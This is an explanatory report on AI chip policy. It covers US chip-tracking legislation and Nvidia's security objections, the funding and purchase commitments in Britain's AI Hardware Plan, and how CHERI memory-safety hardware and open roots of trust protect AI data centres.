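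Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now accepts that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Senators questioned him about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that, according to a federal indictment, helped divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. They also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China has denied the allegation. The scandal helped move the bills forward, but the argument for tracking chips doesn't depend on it.

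The original bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), also contains a commercial argument. If the government could detect smuggling more easily, it might relax export controls and let more countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. This would suit both chip makers and buyers in the Gulf. But the argument does not oblige the government to relax controls, so a company could pay for tracking and still have to wait for its licence.

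The industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

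Foster's account is believable, partly because Nvidia already sells something similar. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* to the Senate, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling. However, the monitoring software Nvidia introduced in December 2025 is optional, and customers install it themselves. Smugglers won't do that, even if honest customers might find the software useful. A legally required system would have to work without the owner's cooperation, which is harder to engineer.

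### Would built-in controls create weaknesses?

Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that any hidden control built into a chip would help hackers, because nobody can guarantee that only the right people will use it. His main example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in government access. A researcher soon found a flaw in it, and the project failed.

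Reber wrote this days after China accused Nvidia of already having such controls. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Chinese officials cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and said American experts had revealed that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

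They did not describe a mechanism or publish any evidence that the H20 contained one. A proposal in Congress to require tracking in future chips doesn't prove that earlier chips have it. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese accelerators. Still, if the Chip Security Act passes, Chinese officials will be able to point to an American law that requires chip makers to check on their products abroad. Beijing has already denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

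Reber and the Chinese officials both discussed location tracking and remote shutdown together, but the two features carry very different dangers. A chip that reports its location needs a secret key and a program that signs a reply. Nvidia's recent accelerators already have such a key and use it for attestation. An attacker who abused location reporting might learn where a chip is or send it repeated requests, but could not use the feature to read the model or stop the chip.

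Location reporting still has some risks. A program that listens to the network can have bugs, as the many flaws in server management controllers show. Designers could reduce this risk by passing each challenge through the customer's own server, so that the accelerator never connects directly to the internet. Under the March version of the bill, the Commerce Department may keep a list of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman thinks this should be compulsory because it would help enforcement. The list would also be useful to a thief or a hostile military, although a data centre large enough to train a leading model is hard to hide anyway.

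Reber's objection is much stronger against remote disabling, which requires a chip to stop working on an outside command. Anyone who controls the signing key for that command, whether a spy, a blackmailed employee or a government with a grievance, could shut down a large number of accelerators at once. Even if the key were secure, a foreign customer would have reason to worry, because the United States could order Nvidia to use it in a trade dispute. A British buyer who remembers how the Technology Prosperity Deal stalled would find this plausible.

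An expiring licence would let a chip run for a fixed period, say 90 days, before it needed a new signed permission. The chip would stop if the licence server failed or the supplier refused to renew. Nobody could shut it down instantly, so customers would have more warning than with a shutdown command, but the supplier would have the same power over them. The idea appeals to supporters of strict export controls because a smuggled chip would also stop, without anyone having to find it.

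Nvidia's objection to remote disabling is weak against the basic requirements of the Chip Security Act, because none of the three mechanisms that Newsroom America lists would switch off a chip. The objection would become serious if the Commerce Department later chose remote disabling as one of the "enhanced" mechanisms it may require.

Nvidia already has a limited power of this kind, because it can revoke the certificates that its accelerators use for attestation. A confidential AI service that checks for revoked certificates could then stop working at its next restart. The accelerator would keep working for anyone who didn't require attestation.

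## How do governments support new AI hardware?

Besides licensing exports of existing chips, governments fund the development of new ones, because new chip companies often run out of money before they have any customers. Britain's AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 is a useful example because ministers wanted it to support a company from its first design to exports, and they have published most of the funding amounts.

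### Why new chip companies struggle

Designing a leading-edge chip costs $50 million to $100 million, and manufacturing it costs about another $100 million, according to *Building a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry in the UK* (2025) by the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. A factory costs about $20 billion, so most new companies only design chips and pay a specialist such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them.

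A chip's design costs the same however many chips the company sells. A $100 million design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 100,000 of them. If it sells only 1,000, the design adds $100,000 per chip, which is more than most buyers would pay for a finished accelerator.

Chip design is also slow. CST allows for about 100 people per design, including those who test the chip and write its low-level software, and AI models may change before they finish. In a 2024 announcement published by Semiconductor Digest, the British start-up Fractile compared designing a chip for one type of model to shooting at a moving target. Engineers also can't fix a mistake in a finished chip as they would in software, and may have to pay the factory to make a new version.

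Even a company with a good design may struggle to get it made. The UK government acknowledges that small companies have trouble getting access to leading-edge factories, and that Britain is short of facilities for pilot production.

The company then has to find a customer. Chip companies must pay for engineering, manufacturing and software before customers can test the product in a working data centre, as Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) points out. An operator wants to see a new accelerator run reliably for months before ordering thousands, but the start-up can't afford the large installation that would provide this evidence until somebody places an order.

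The need for public funding is unproven, since private investment is already rising sharply. European start-ups in AI computing, hardware and data centres raised €4.3 billion in 2025, up from €1.6 billion the year before, according to Sifted's *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure*. The British government argues that money is still scarce between a working prototype and a finished product. It also worries about who ends up owning the successful companies. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* reports that Britain keeps losing its best chip companies to foreign buyers. Japan's SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and the AI chip company Graphcore in 2024.

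### Where the £1.1 billion goes

The British plan has four main sums, and several of the smaller figures in press reports are parts of them.

| Main sum | What it contains |
|---|---|
| £120 million for innovation | Grants, prototyping and joint research; at least £20 million of it for the Scaling Inference Lab |
| £80 million for skills | £48 million for bursaries, school outreach and teaching; £12 million for a doctoral training centre; £20 million for other PhD students |
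| £750 million for a supercomputer | £150 million for the advance market commitment; £250 million for other specialised chips; £350 million for established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure |
| Up to £150 million for a venture fund | Investment by the state-owned British Business Bank in a fund for hardware companies |

These add up to £1.1 billion. The £18 million Hardware Security R&D Programme appears to be extra, as does the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which can also invest in other kinds of AI company. Only £45 million of the skills money was new, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

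The £150 million for buying chips is separate from the £150 million for the venture fund. The government is also planning another £750 million supercomputer, in Edinburgh, for scientific modelling, which is not part of the plan.

Raconteur counts £520 million for buying or developing chips, made up of £400 million for specialised chips and £120 million for innovation. This is probably the best measure of direct help for new hardware, although it includes the Lab's test systems. Much of the other £350 million for the supercomputer will go to established suppliers and builders.

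### Developing a prototype

A company with little more than an idea can seek an early grant, help with a prototype or a place in a joint research project. British officials also want to make chip design software cheaper for small companies and find them reliable manufacturers, mostly abroad. They do not plan to build a leading-edge chip factory in Britain.

A grant is useful at this stage because the company doesn't have to repay it if the design fails, but this also means taxpayers lose the money if officials choose badly. After the Lab's share, at most £100 million remains for everything else, which is about enough to design one or two leading-edge chips by CST's cost figures. Officials will therefore probably fund many small prototypes and leave the expensive part to private investors.

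CST wanted companies in Britain to launch 50 new AI chip products in five years. Designing and manufacturing each product would cost $150 million to $200 million, for a total of $7.5 billion to $10 billion, and most of the money would come from investors.

CST estimates that it would also take about 12,000 new chip designers. The plan raises the number of undergraduate bursaries from 300 a year to 500 by 2027–28. If all 1,200 bursaries over the three years went to different students, and every one of them became a chip designer, they would make up a tenth of the designers needed.

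### What the Scaling Inference Lab tests

Once the company has a prototype, it can take it to the Scaling Inference Lab. Inference means running a trained model. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, set up the Lab with £50 million, and an organisation called CommonAI runs it. In December 2026 ministers raised their contribution from £20 million to £25 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026).

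Engineers there build new chips into complete systems and run real AI workloads on them. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, the aim is to compare each full system's performance with that of commercial products.

Testing the full system matters because a chip speeds up only part of the work. If it makes a share p of the running time s times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

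Fractile initially aimed to run models 100 times faster than existing hardware, with its circuits carrying out 99.99% of the operations. If those operations also took up 99.99% of the time, the whole job would run about 99 times faster. But if 5% of the time went on moving data between machines and running ordinary software, which the circuits don't speed up, the job would run only about 17 times faster. That would still be an excellent result, but a buyer who had planned for 100 would need about six times as many chips.

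Fractile has since told investors that its hardware would be 25 times faster at a tenth of the cost, according to The Next Web (2026). As of May 2026, it had disclosed only simulations and results from small pieces of silicon, so it still had to show that a complete system could do this.

The Lab has few public results so far. The Cabinet Office says the Lab is already running real workloads on British hardware, but government announcements include no speed, cost or energy figures. The government's main example is Oriole Networks, a London start-up that uses light to move data between chips. Through the Lab, Oriole and the American chip maker AMD are preparing a large system that ministers describe as a world first. In September, ARIA (2026) was still recruiting a director for the Lab.

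Ministers also want the Lab to provide evidence that investors and customers can trust, and to promote British hardware to large cloud companies and AI developers. These aims may conflict, because a lab that promotes hardware has little reason to publish bad results about it. Buyers would learn more if the Lab published every test result under the same rules, including failures, but fewer companies might then volunteer their prototypes.

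Companies will have a second site for demonstrating hardware, the £9.8 million AIRR Foundry at Durham University. It is a small supercomputer where prospective customers and investors can watch a new chip run real AI workloads.

### A supercomputer made of different chips

If the tests go well, the company will then need an installation large enough to impress commercial buyers. The government's £750 million supercomputer is meant to provide one. It will join the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded machines that researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free.

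Officials call the machine heterogeneous because it will combine several kinds of processor. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to possible hosts, describes a "spine" of general-purpose AI hardware from an established supplier, surrounded by modules of specialised inference chips. Software will coordinate the parts, and engineers may later add a quantum computer.

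The first phase, including the chips from the advance market commitment, should start in early 2028 and use up to 10 megawatts. The second should follow in the 2029–30 financial year and bring the total to 20 to 30 megawatts. That is at most a tenth of the smallest sites the Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to build. It is large enough to test new chips properly, but a cloud company planning a far bigger data centre may want further proof.

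The spine makes the project less risky, because researchers will still have a conventional supercomputer if one of the new chips disappoints. Software may be the harder problem. Most AI programs already run on Nvidia's GPUs, and researchers with free access to both kinds of hardware may not bother to adapt their code for an unfamiliar chip, which would leave the start-up's installation with few users.

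Possible hosts had until 10 August 2026 to respond. Officials will consider whether a site has two standard security certifications or a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028. The first phase is due to start well before then, so the new chips could run for most of a year at a site that is still working towards certification.

### The advance market commitment

The UK government has made a binding promise to buy AI inference chips that are still in development, provided the finished chips outperform the best current hardware and meet a specification agreed beforehand. According to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, ministers modelled the promise on the government's purchase of Covid vaccines.

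UK ministers first promised up to £100 million for AI hardware in November 2025. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, admitted that this "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the United States and China. In the June plan, ministers raised the amount to £150 million and promised contracts in the summer. They announced contracts worth £146.8 million on 6 December. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) notes that official documents do not explain the £3.2 million difference.

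Three British companies won contracts. The government has not disclosed how they will share the money, and very little is public about what each must deliver.

| Company | What it is developing | What it is known to owe | State investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractile | Chips that do their arithmetic inside memory cells, to save moving data | Hardware for the AIRR; no public quantity or specification | Yes, announced in November 2026 |
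| OLIX | Chips, networking and lasers for running models | Hardware for the AIRR; no public quantity or specification | Yes, announced in August 2026 |
| Lumai | Processors that use light to calculate | Its Iris servers; no public quantity or specification | None mentioned with the contract |

The table is based on the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) and Business Quarter, with information on OLIX's technology from The Stack.

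The government does not appear to have published what happens if a chip fails. The closest answer is in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter to a House of Lords committee in which Narayan (2025) wrote that the government would buy chips "once companies reach" a high performance benchmark. Taken literally, this means a company whose chip missed the benchmark would get nothing. But the letter came a year before the contracts, which could include payments along the way, extra time or a lower price for a slower chip.

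The benchmark could cause arguments. A chip that beats everything on sale in December 2026 may be ordinary by early 2028, because Nvidia and its rivals will have released new products. If the contracts use the 2026 standard, taxpayers may buy hardware that is already outdated. If the standard rises over time, the companies would again face Fractile's problem of a moving target.

The delay until December also leaves the companies little more than a year before the first phase is due to start. A factory usually needs several months to make a leading-edge chip, so a company without a nearly finished design would probably miss that date.

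### What the promise is worth

Suppose a chip costs £40 million to develop and would earn £100 million if it succeeded. It works with a probability of 0.6. If it works, a first buyer appears with a probability of 0.5, and without one the company sells nothing. The expected return is:

without a commitment: 0.6 × 0.5 × £100 million = £30 million

with a commitment: 0.6 × 1 × £100 million = £60 million

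After the £40 million cost, the company would lose £10 million on average without the commitment and gain £20 million with it. An investor who cared only about averages would fund the chip with the commitment but not without it, even though its chance of working is the same.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Case | Expected return | After development costs |
|---|---|---|
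| No support | £30 million | −£10 million |
| Commitment for the full £100 million | £60 million | +£20 million |
| The same, but the chip works with a probability of only 0.3 | £30 million | −£10 million |
| Commitment for £49 million; other buyers for the remaining £51 million appear with a probability of 0.5 | £44.7 million | +£4.7 million |
| Commitment for the full £100 million, paid after three years, to investors who want 20% a year | £34.7 million in today's money | −£5.3 million |
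| No commitment, but a £10 million grant | £30 million | £0 |

The third case shows the main limit of a purchase commitment, which is that it removes the risk that nobody will buy the chip but not the risk that the chip won't work. A grant can help with the second risk, but it means spending public money on some chips that fail.

The £49 million in the fourth case is what each British company would get if they shared the £146.8 million equally. That is well under half of CST's figure for designing and manufacturing a leading-edge chip. The commitment makes the project only just worthwhile unless the government's order also persuades other customers to buy, which ministers are counting on.

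As the fifth case shows, a start-up with a signed contract may still need patient investors. The start-up spends the £40 million years before it delivers anything, and under a strict commitment the government pays only at the end. A bank might lend against the contract, but it would look closely at the terms covering failure, which are unpublished.

### Growing, and staying British

A company with a working product needs far more money to manufacture it in quantity. The British Business Bank plans to put up to £150 million into a fund led by Playground Global, an American investment firm whose partners include former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger. The investment would be the bank's largest in a fund, but in June it still depended on legal negotiations and due diligence.

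The company can also seek investment from the Sovereign AI Fund, sell to government cloud projects or use state-backed export finance. Amazon has offered British chip designers up to £25 million in cloud credits, although it designs its own AI chips and could compete with them.

Ministers have already chosen some companies to back. In November 2026, the Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile. The government valued the company at over £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). Less than a month later, Fractile won one of the three purchase contracts.

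Critics of picking winners usually argue that officials know less about a technology than its investors do and find it hard to abandon a failing project. Private investors also put money into Fractile, so the government was not relying on its officials' judgement alone. But their enthusiasm also suggests that Fractile may not have needed the help. An equal share of the contracts would be less than a tenth of what it had just raised. Ministers had announced the promise of a first customer a year earlier, which may have attracted some of those investors, but nobody outside the deal can tell how much it mattered. Public money probably makes more difference to a company that investors find harder to value.

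The state now owns shares in Fractile and OLIX and is also their customer. If one of their chips narrowly missed its benchmark, officials would have a financial reason to pass it anyway. An independent test with published results would largely remove suspicion of favouritism, and the Scaling Inference Lab could run it if its promotional role did not interfere.

State support also does not guarantee that a company will stay British. The government has not said whether the purchase contracts restrict a foreign takeover. A successful installation in a national supercomputer might make a company more attractive to a foreign buyer.

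Ministers' target of 5% of the world market for AI chips is better read as an aspiration than a forecast. They say this share would bring Britain $50 billion a year by the early 2030s. But an official study published on the same day as the plan projects revenue of about £14 billion for the whole British semiconductor sector in 2030, or £17 billion if it grows quickly.

In December the Cabinet Office claimed to have "delivered" more than £300 million in six months, but nearly half of that is the three contracts, for hardware that is not due until 2028.

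### The United States and the European Union

American and European governments have spent most of their chip money on factories, which CST describes as more of a "nation state activity" than chip design. The table gives the main sums. Because they cover different periods and purposes, they are more useful for judging the scale of each instrument than for comparing how generous governments are to AI start-ups.

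| Instrument | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | £120 million for AI hardware innovation | $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research, under the CHIPS Act of 2022 | About €3.3 billion from the EU budget under the Chips Act of 2023, plus larger national grants |
| Equity stakes | Part of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund; up to £150 million for a venture fund | $8.9 billion for about 10% of Intel | Smaller stakes through the European Innovation Council's fund |
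| Purchases | £400 million for specialised chips in one supercomputer | Supercomputers for national laboratories, including two in a $1 billion partnership with AMD | Supercomputers bought jointly by the EU and member states |

CHIPS Act grants do little directly for a company like Fractile, because it doesn't own a factory. They can help indirectly if new American plants make it easier to book production. Critics of the grants point to Intel, which won the largest award, nearly $7.9 billion, and then delayed its plant in Ohio. The United States also gives chip manufacturers a tax credit, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025. Officials don't have to choose which companies receive the credit, but some of it goes to factories that companies would have built anyway.

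In August 2025, the Trump administration turned unpaid grants and other promised funding for Intel into shares. Unlike grants, shares let taxpayers gain if Intel recovers. In return, the government gave up its right to reclaim earlier payments if Intel failed to meet its obligations. The government also now part-owns a competitor of Nvidia and AMD, whose exports it licenses. Britain is in a similar position with Fractile and OLIX, on a much smaller scale.

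American national laboratories, which have long bought unusual computers and tested young companies' AI chips, offer the closest parallel to the British commitment. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago was an early customer of Cerebras, which makes an AI chip the size of a dinner plate. Cerebras raised more than $5.5 billion when it listed its shares in May 2026, according to EconoTimes. The laboratories gave Cerebras credibility, but most of its revenue in the first half of 2024 came from one customer, G42 in the United Arab Emirates. A British company will likewise need large commercial orders soon after its first government order.

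The laboratories have also paid for development directly. In 2017 the Department of Energy gave six companies, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia, a total of $258 million over three years to develop technology for its next supercomputers. The companies had to cover at least 40% of the cost, which gave them a reason to drop weak ideas, but a start-up without other income would have struggled to pay its share.

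The EU's Chips Act was meant to bring in €43 billion of public and private money and raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In 2025, EU auditors judged the 20% target very unlikely to be met. Most of the public money comes from member states, so rich countries can offer the most. Germany promised Intel nearly €10 billion for a plant in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in 2025, before construction began.

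The EU funds some AI chip design. In 2025 its supercomputing body awarded the Dutch company Axelera AI up to €61.6 million to develop an inference chip. That is more than any of the three British companies would get from an equal split, but the grant is for development, so Axelera still has to find customers.

The EU is revising its 2023 Chips Act under the name Chips Act 2.0. As of December 2026, the new version is not in force, so companies still depend on the 2023 act and on their national governments.

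## How is security research built into hardware programmes?

Britain's AI Hardware Plan has one fund specifically for security, the £18 million Hardware Security R&D Programme. The government wants it to bring companies, universities and public bodies together on problems such as memory security, and to help turn their research into commercial products. The £18 million equals about 1.6% of the plan's £1.1 billion total.

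That percentage leaves out other public money for secure hardware. In November 2025, Innovate UK, the innovation agency within the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), awarded almost £15 million to three companies that want to put CHERI into products. It gave another £6.1 million to projects on the tools and software they need, according to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*. UKRI also plans to pay up to about £6.2 million towards a centre for commercialising CHERI, according to its call for applicants. With the £18 million, these sums come to about £45 million, or 4% of the plan's total.

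The Ministry of Defence has also given a smaller grant to SCI Semiconductor, a CHERI chip company, according to the UK government's *DTEP funding for SCI the CHERI on the cake*. Companies could also spend part of the plan's £120 million for hardware innovation on security, but the plan does not require them to.

### The Secure Hardware Lab

On 8 December 2026, ministers announced a Secure Hardware Lab as part of the £18 million programme. The Cabinet Office says lowRISC, a non-profit chip engineering company in Cambridge, will deliver it. The Lab is mainly a shared collection of open chip designs, tools and test chips. It may also pay manufacturing fees for university researchers, who often have good ideas about hardware security but no way to get a chip made.

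UKRI's *Open-source semiconductor security*, the first call for projects, offers one-year grants from 1 April 2027. Each project can cost up to £300,000, of which UKRI pays 80%. Researchers will start with an existing design for a root of trust, which they can run in simulation or on an FPGA, a chip that can be reconfigured after manufacture. Suggested topics include new attacks, ways to detect faults, secure updates and chip-design software that spots security mistakes. In a second round, expected around autumn 2027, researchers should get physical test chips and a more complex design.

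The first projects end on 31 March 2028. The British AI chips that the government has promised to buy are due in early 2028, so this research will come too late to change them, but it may help with later hardware.

UKRI also requires every project partner to have its headquarters in Britain. That keeps the money and skills in the country, but it rules out Nvidia and AMD, whose processors and accelerators British data centres use. A researcher who finds a better way to protect an accelerator's firmware would have to persuade those companies separately to adopt it.

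The Lab depends heavily on lowRISC, which also hosts the best-known open root of trust and won one of the three CHERI product grants. One small organisation therefore strongly influences which secure designs British researchers learn to use. But because the designs are open, another organisation could take them over if lowRISC failed.

### How CHERI checks a pointer

Much of the memory security work in Britain builds on CHERI, which changes the pointer, the number a program uses to find something in memory. An ordinary 64-bit pointer contains only an address, so the processor cannot check whether the program should be reading there. CHERI replaces the pointer with a capability, which has 128 bits plus one hidden bit called a tag.

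1. When a program asks for a block of memory, it receives a capability with the block's address, its lower and upper bounds, and permissions such as reading or writing.
2. The processor sets the tag to show that the capability is genuine. Programs cannot set the tag themselves.
3. Each time the program uses the capability, the processor checks the tag, the permissions and the bounds. If any check fails, it refuses the access and reports an error.
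4. The program can make a new capability with narrower bounds, but not wider ones. If anyone overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working.

Suppose a server stores a user's 16-byte message at addresses 1000 to 1015 and an encryption key at addresses 1016 to 1031. The user claims that the message is 32 bytes long and asks the server to repeat it. The programmer forgot to make the server check the length.

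| What the program tries to read | Ordinary processor | Processor with CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses 1000 to 1015 | Returns the message | Returns the message, because it is within bounds |
| Address 1016 | Returns the first byte of the key | Refuses and reports an error |
| Addresses 1017 to 1031 | Returns the rest of the key | The program has already stopped |

Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, leaked secrets in much this way. CHERI doesn't remove the programmer's mistake, but an attacker who tries to exploit it triggers an error instead of getting the key. The program usually crashes unless it was written to handle the error, so an attacker could still take the service offline. For a developer worried about stolen keys or model weights, an outage is better than a leak.

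CHERI can only enforce the bounds it receives. Many fast programs allocate one large block of memory and divide it up themselves. Unless a programmer narrows the capability for each piece, the program can still read from one piece into the next. Freed memory needs separate treatment, because an old capability may still point to it after another part of the program has started using it. The operating system has to find those old capabilities and cancel them, which takes time.

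### From Cambridge to a chip on a board

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, developed CHERI, at first with US defence research funding. In 2019 the British government launched Digital Security by Design to make it usable by industry. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge collaborates with Arm to improve computer security* gives the original budget as £70 million of public money and up to £117 million from companies such as Google and Microsoft. By the end, UKRI had put in £83.5 million and counted £270 million from industry, though much of the industry total was spent on companies' own related research rather than the programme's projects.

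Arm used the programme to build Morello, a prototype processor and board based on its high-performance Neoverse N1 design, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog. British companies could try it from 2022.

Officials had hoped that Arm would then add CHERI to its standard designs and that phone makers would adopt it. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) describes this as unlikely in the medium term. According to the report, the technology works, but the cost of updating all the phone software is prohibitive unless a major supplier demands it. In July 2025 no product based on the programme was in use, so it had not yet prevented any attacks. The programme missed its target of 200 companies giving Morello a positive evaluation but beat its targets for training and jobs, which will matter if the chips sell.

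CHERI is reaching the market first in microcontrollers, the small chips that run industrial equipment and connected devices. SCI Semiconductor had received its first ICENI chips from the factory by March 2026, according to *ICENI on a development board* (CHERIoT, 2026), a post by one of the company's founders. They were the first silicon version of CHERIoT, a form of CHERI for microcontrollers. The slides for *Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025) gave early 2026 as the planned date for high-volume production, with the chips running at up to 300 megahertz. In September the company was still raising money to expand production, and got £5 million (Today's Startup News, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept*, 2026).

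Developers who only want to experiment can buy Sonata, a test board that cost about £330 in 2025, and chip designers can license a CHERI processor from Codasip. Neither is a server processor. *CHERI Adoption*, from the technology's trade body, the CHERI Alliance, lists limited production silicon, a shortage of skills, incomplete standards and weak commercial demand among the main barriers to adoption.

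### Flaws prevented, code changed and speed lost

Supporters' figures for CHERI's benefits are impressive but need careful reading. UKRI's *Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes* (2025) makes the headline claim that CHERI could stop 100% of past memory safety flaws, but the explanation below it gives a range of 70% to 100%, depending on the software. The document also estimates that memory errors cause about 70% of all reported vulnerabilities. Multiplying the two suggests that CHERI could stop 49% to 70% of reported vulnerabilities. This fits an earlier estimate of about two-thirds from UKRI (2025), which relied on theoretical studies of flaws that companies had already patched.

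The share could be much smaller in some software. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) classified 1,448 published database vulnerabilities and attributed only 6.4% to memory errors. They used a language model to sort the vulnerabilities, counted only those for which it gave the same answer three times, and call the results estimates. Even a figure several times higher would be well below 70%. An AI data centre runs both kinds of software, so its operator should check its own record of flaws before assuming that CHERI would remove most of them.

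Programmers usually have to change little of their code. UKRI gives a range from less than 0.1% to 2%. To move the Redis database to Morello, Meignan--Masson and colleagues added 140 lines and removed 33, out of 281,000. SQLite needed 38 changes in 404,000 lines.

But one missing component can prevent a program from being moved to CHERI. Meignan--Masson and colleagues could not move MySQL because it depends on OpenSSL, an encryption library that had no suitable CHERI version. This helps explain how UKRI's programme could report tiny changes to individual programs while its evaluators called the cost for a whole phone system prohibitive. Somebody has to adapt every library, retest everything and then maintain it.

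The loss of speed varies even more. On Morello, Redis took 5% longer on average and LevelDB, another database, took 53% longer. Capabilities are twice as large as ordinary pointers, so fewer fit in the processor's fast cache memory. Programs that constantly follow pointers slow down the most. In one artificial test of a queue, the delay rose by up to 858%, although the increase fell to 149% when more threads shared the queue.

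The CHERI Alliance, a trade body, is much more optimistic. Its *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility* cites recent tests with an average loss of 3.8% and points to newer processors designed for CHERI from the start. The lower figure is plausible, since Morello is an adapted prototype with four cores. But the Alliance has an interest in a low number, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested complete databases. Data centre operators have little reason to rely on either figure until someone measures AI software on a modern CHERI server.

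The operator can also buy an alternative today, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension. It gives each block of memory, and each pointer to it, one of 16 labels, and the processor checks that they match. On a commercial server this slowed Redis by 1% and LevelDB by 7%. The protection is weaker than CHERI's bounds check, which doesn't depend on chance. A stray pointer has roughly a one in 16 chance of carrying the right label, so an attacker who can try many times will eventually succeed. Many operators would probably accept the weaker protection anyway, because they can't buy CHERI hardware.

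### CHERI in an AI data centre

CHERI would be most useful where the machine runs complicated C or C++ code on data from strangers. For example, a server that accepts images from users has to decode them, and attackers often look for flaws in decoders. With CHERI, programmers could put the decoder in its own compartment, with capabilities only for the image. An attacker who took over the decoder would have no valid pointer to the encryption keys or other users' text.

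| Part of the data centre | What CHERI could stop | What would still get through | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | Memory errors in the operating system, drivers and the program that serves the model | An intruder with an administrator's password | Morello, a research prototype |
| Firmware and management controller | Memory errors in code that handles network messages | Mistakes in the login rules | Small microcontrollers; larger cores in development |
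| Root of trust | Memory errors in code that handles keys | Secrets that leak through power use, without other defences | A design in progress |
| Accelerator | Possibly, memory errors in its control firmware | Flipped bits in weights; harmful programs that stay within bounds | Apparently nothing on sale |

The management controller looks like the best place to start, because an operator could in principle get a safer one without changing the software on the main processor. But these controllers often run Linux, which needs a more capable processor than ICENI. lowRISC is developing a suitable CHERI core with its Innovate UK grant, according to SecurityBrief UK.

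CHERI would not have prevented the best-documented attack on these controllers, which exploited the flaw that CISA added to its list in 2025. The controller accepted information it should have checked, but the program never read outside its memory, so a bounds check would not have detected the attack.

CHERI also adds little protection for most of an accelerator's work. Multiplying a model's weights by its inputs uses few of the complicated pointers that cause security problems in an operating system. If an attacker flips a bit in a weight, the accelerator still reads that weight from the correct address, so CHERI would not catch the change. CHERI could make sense for the small control processors inside accelerators, which run their own firmware, but accelerator makers would have to build it in.

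CHERI also does not close side channels. *FRESCO* (2026), a research paper on CHERI processors, mentions side-channel resistance only as an extension that other researchers have explored.

Physical attacks can also break CHERI, because its designers assumed an attacker who uses only software. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, simulated such attacks for a thesis project at Ericsson. Changing one or two bits, or making the processor skip a check, was enough to overflow a buffer, redirect a program or reuse memory that the program had given up. The simulation let Schreyer hit the right bit every time, which would be much harder on a real chip, but attackers might still manage something similar remotely with Rowhammer. Schreyer recommends adding error correction to the memory that holds capabilities and running the most important checks more than once. CHERI still helped, since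 the attacker needed a physical fault to do what software alone can do on an ordinary processor.

### Why an open root of trust helps the buyer

The Lab's first design is a root of trust, which is a sensible choice because secure boot and attestation both depend on this component, and the buyer usually has to take the manufacturer's word for how it works, as with Nvidia's H100.

OpenTitan, which lowRISC hosts, is a root of trust whose design anyone can read. The project began in 2018, and lowRISC says OpenTitan is now in production for Google's Chromebooks and data centres. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*, the next version will add CHERI, and engineers expect to keep developing it in public through the first half of 2027. AMI, whose management controller software contained the flaw on CISA's list, joined the project in 2026.

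A British agency that wants to protect a server built in Taiwan with American processors can ask for the plans of a closed root of trust, but it may get only a confidential summary. If the root of trust is open, the agency's specialists can read the circuit descriptions, rerun the published tests and look for a hidden command that releases the keys. If they don't have time, they can hire a laboratory independent of the supplier. They can also compare their findings with those of other governments, which confidentiality agreements often prevent for closed designs.

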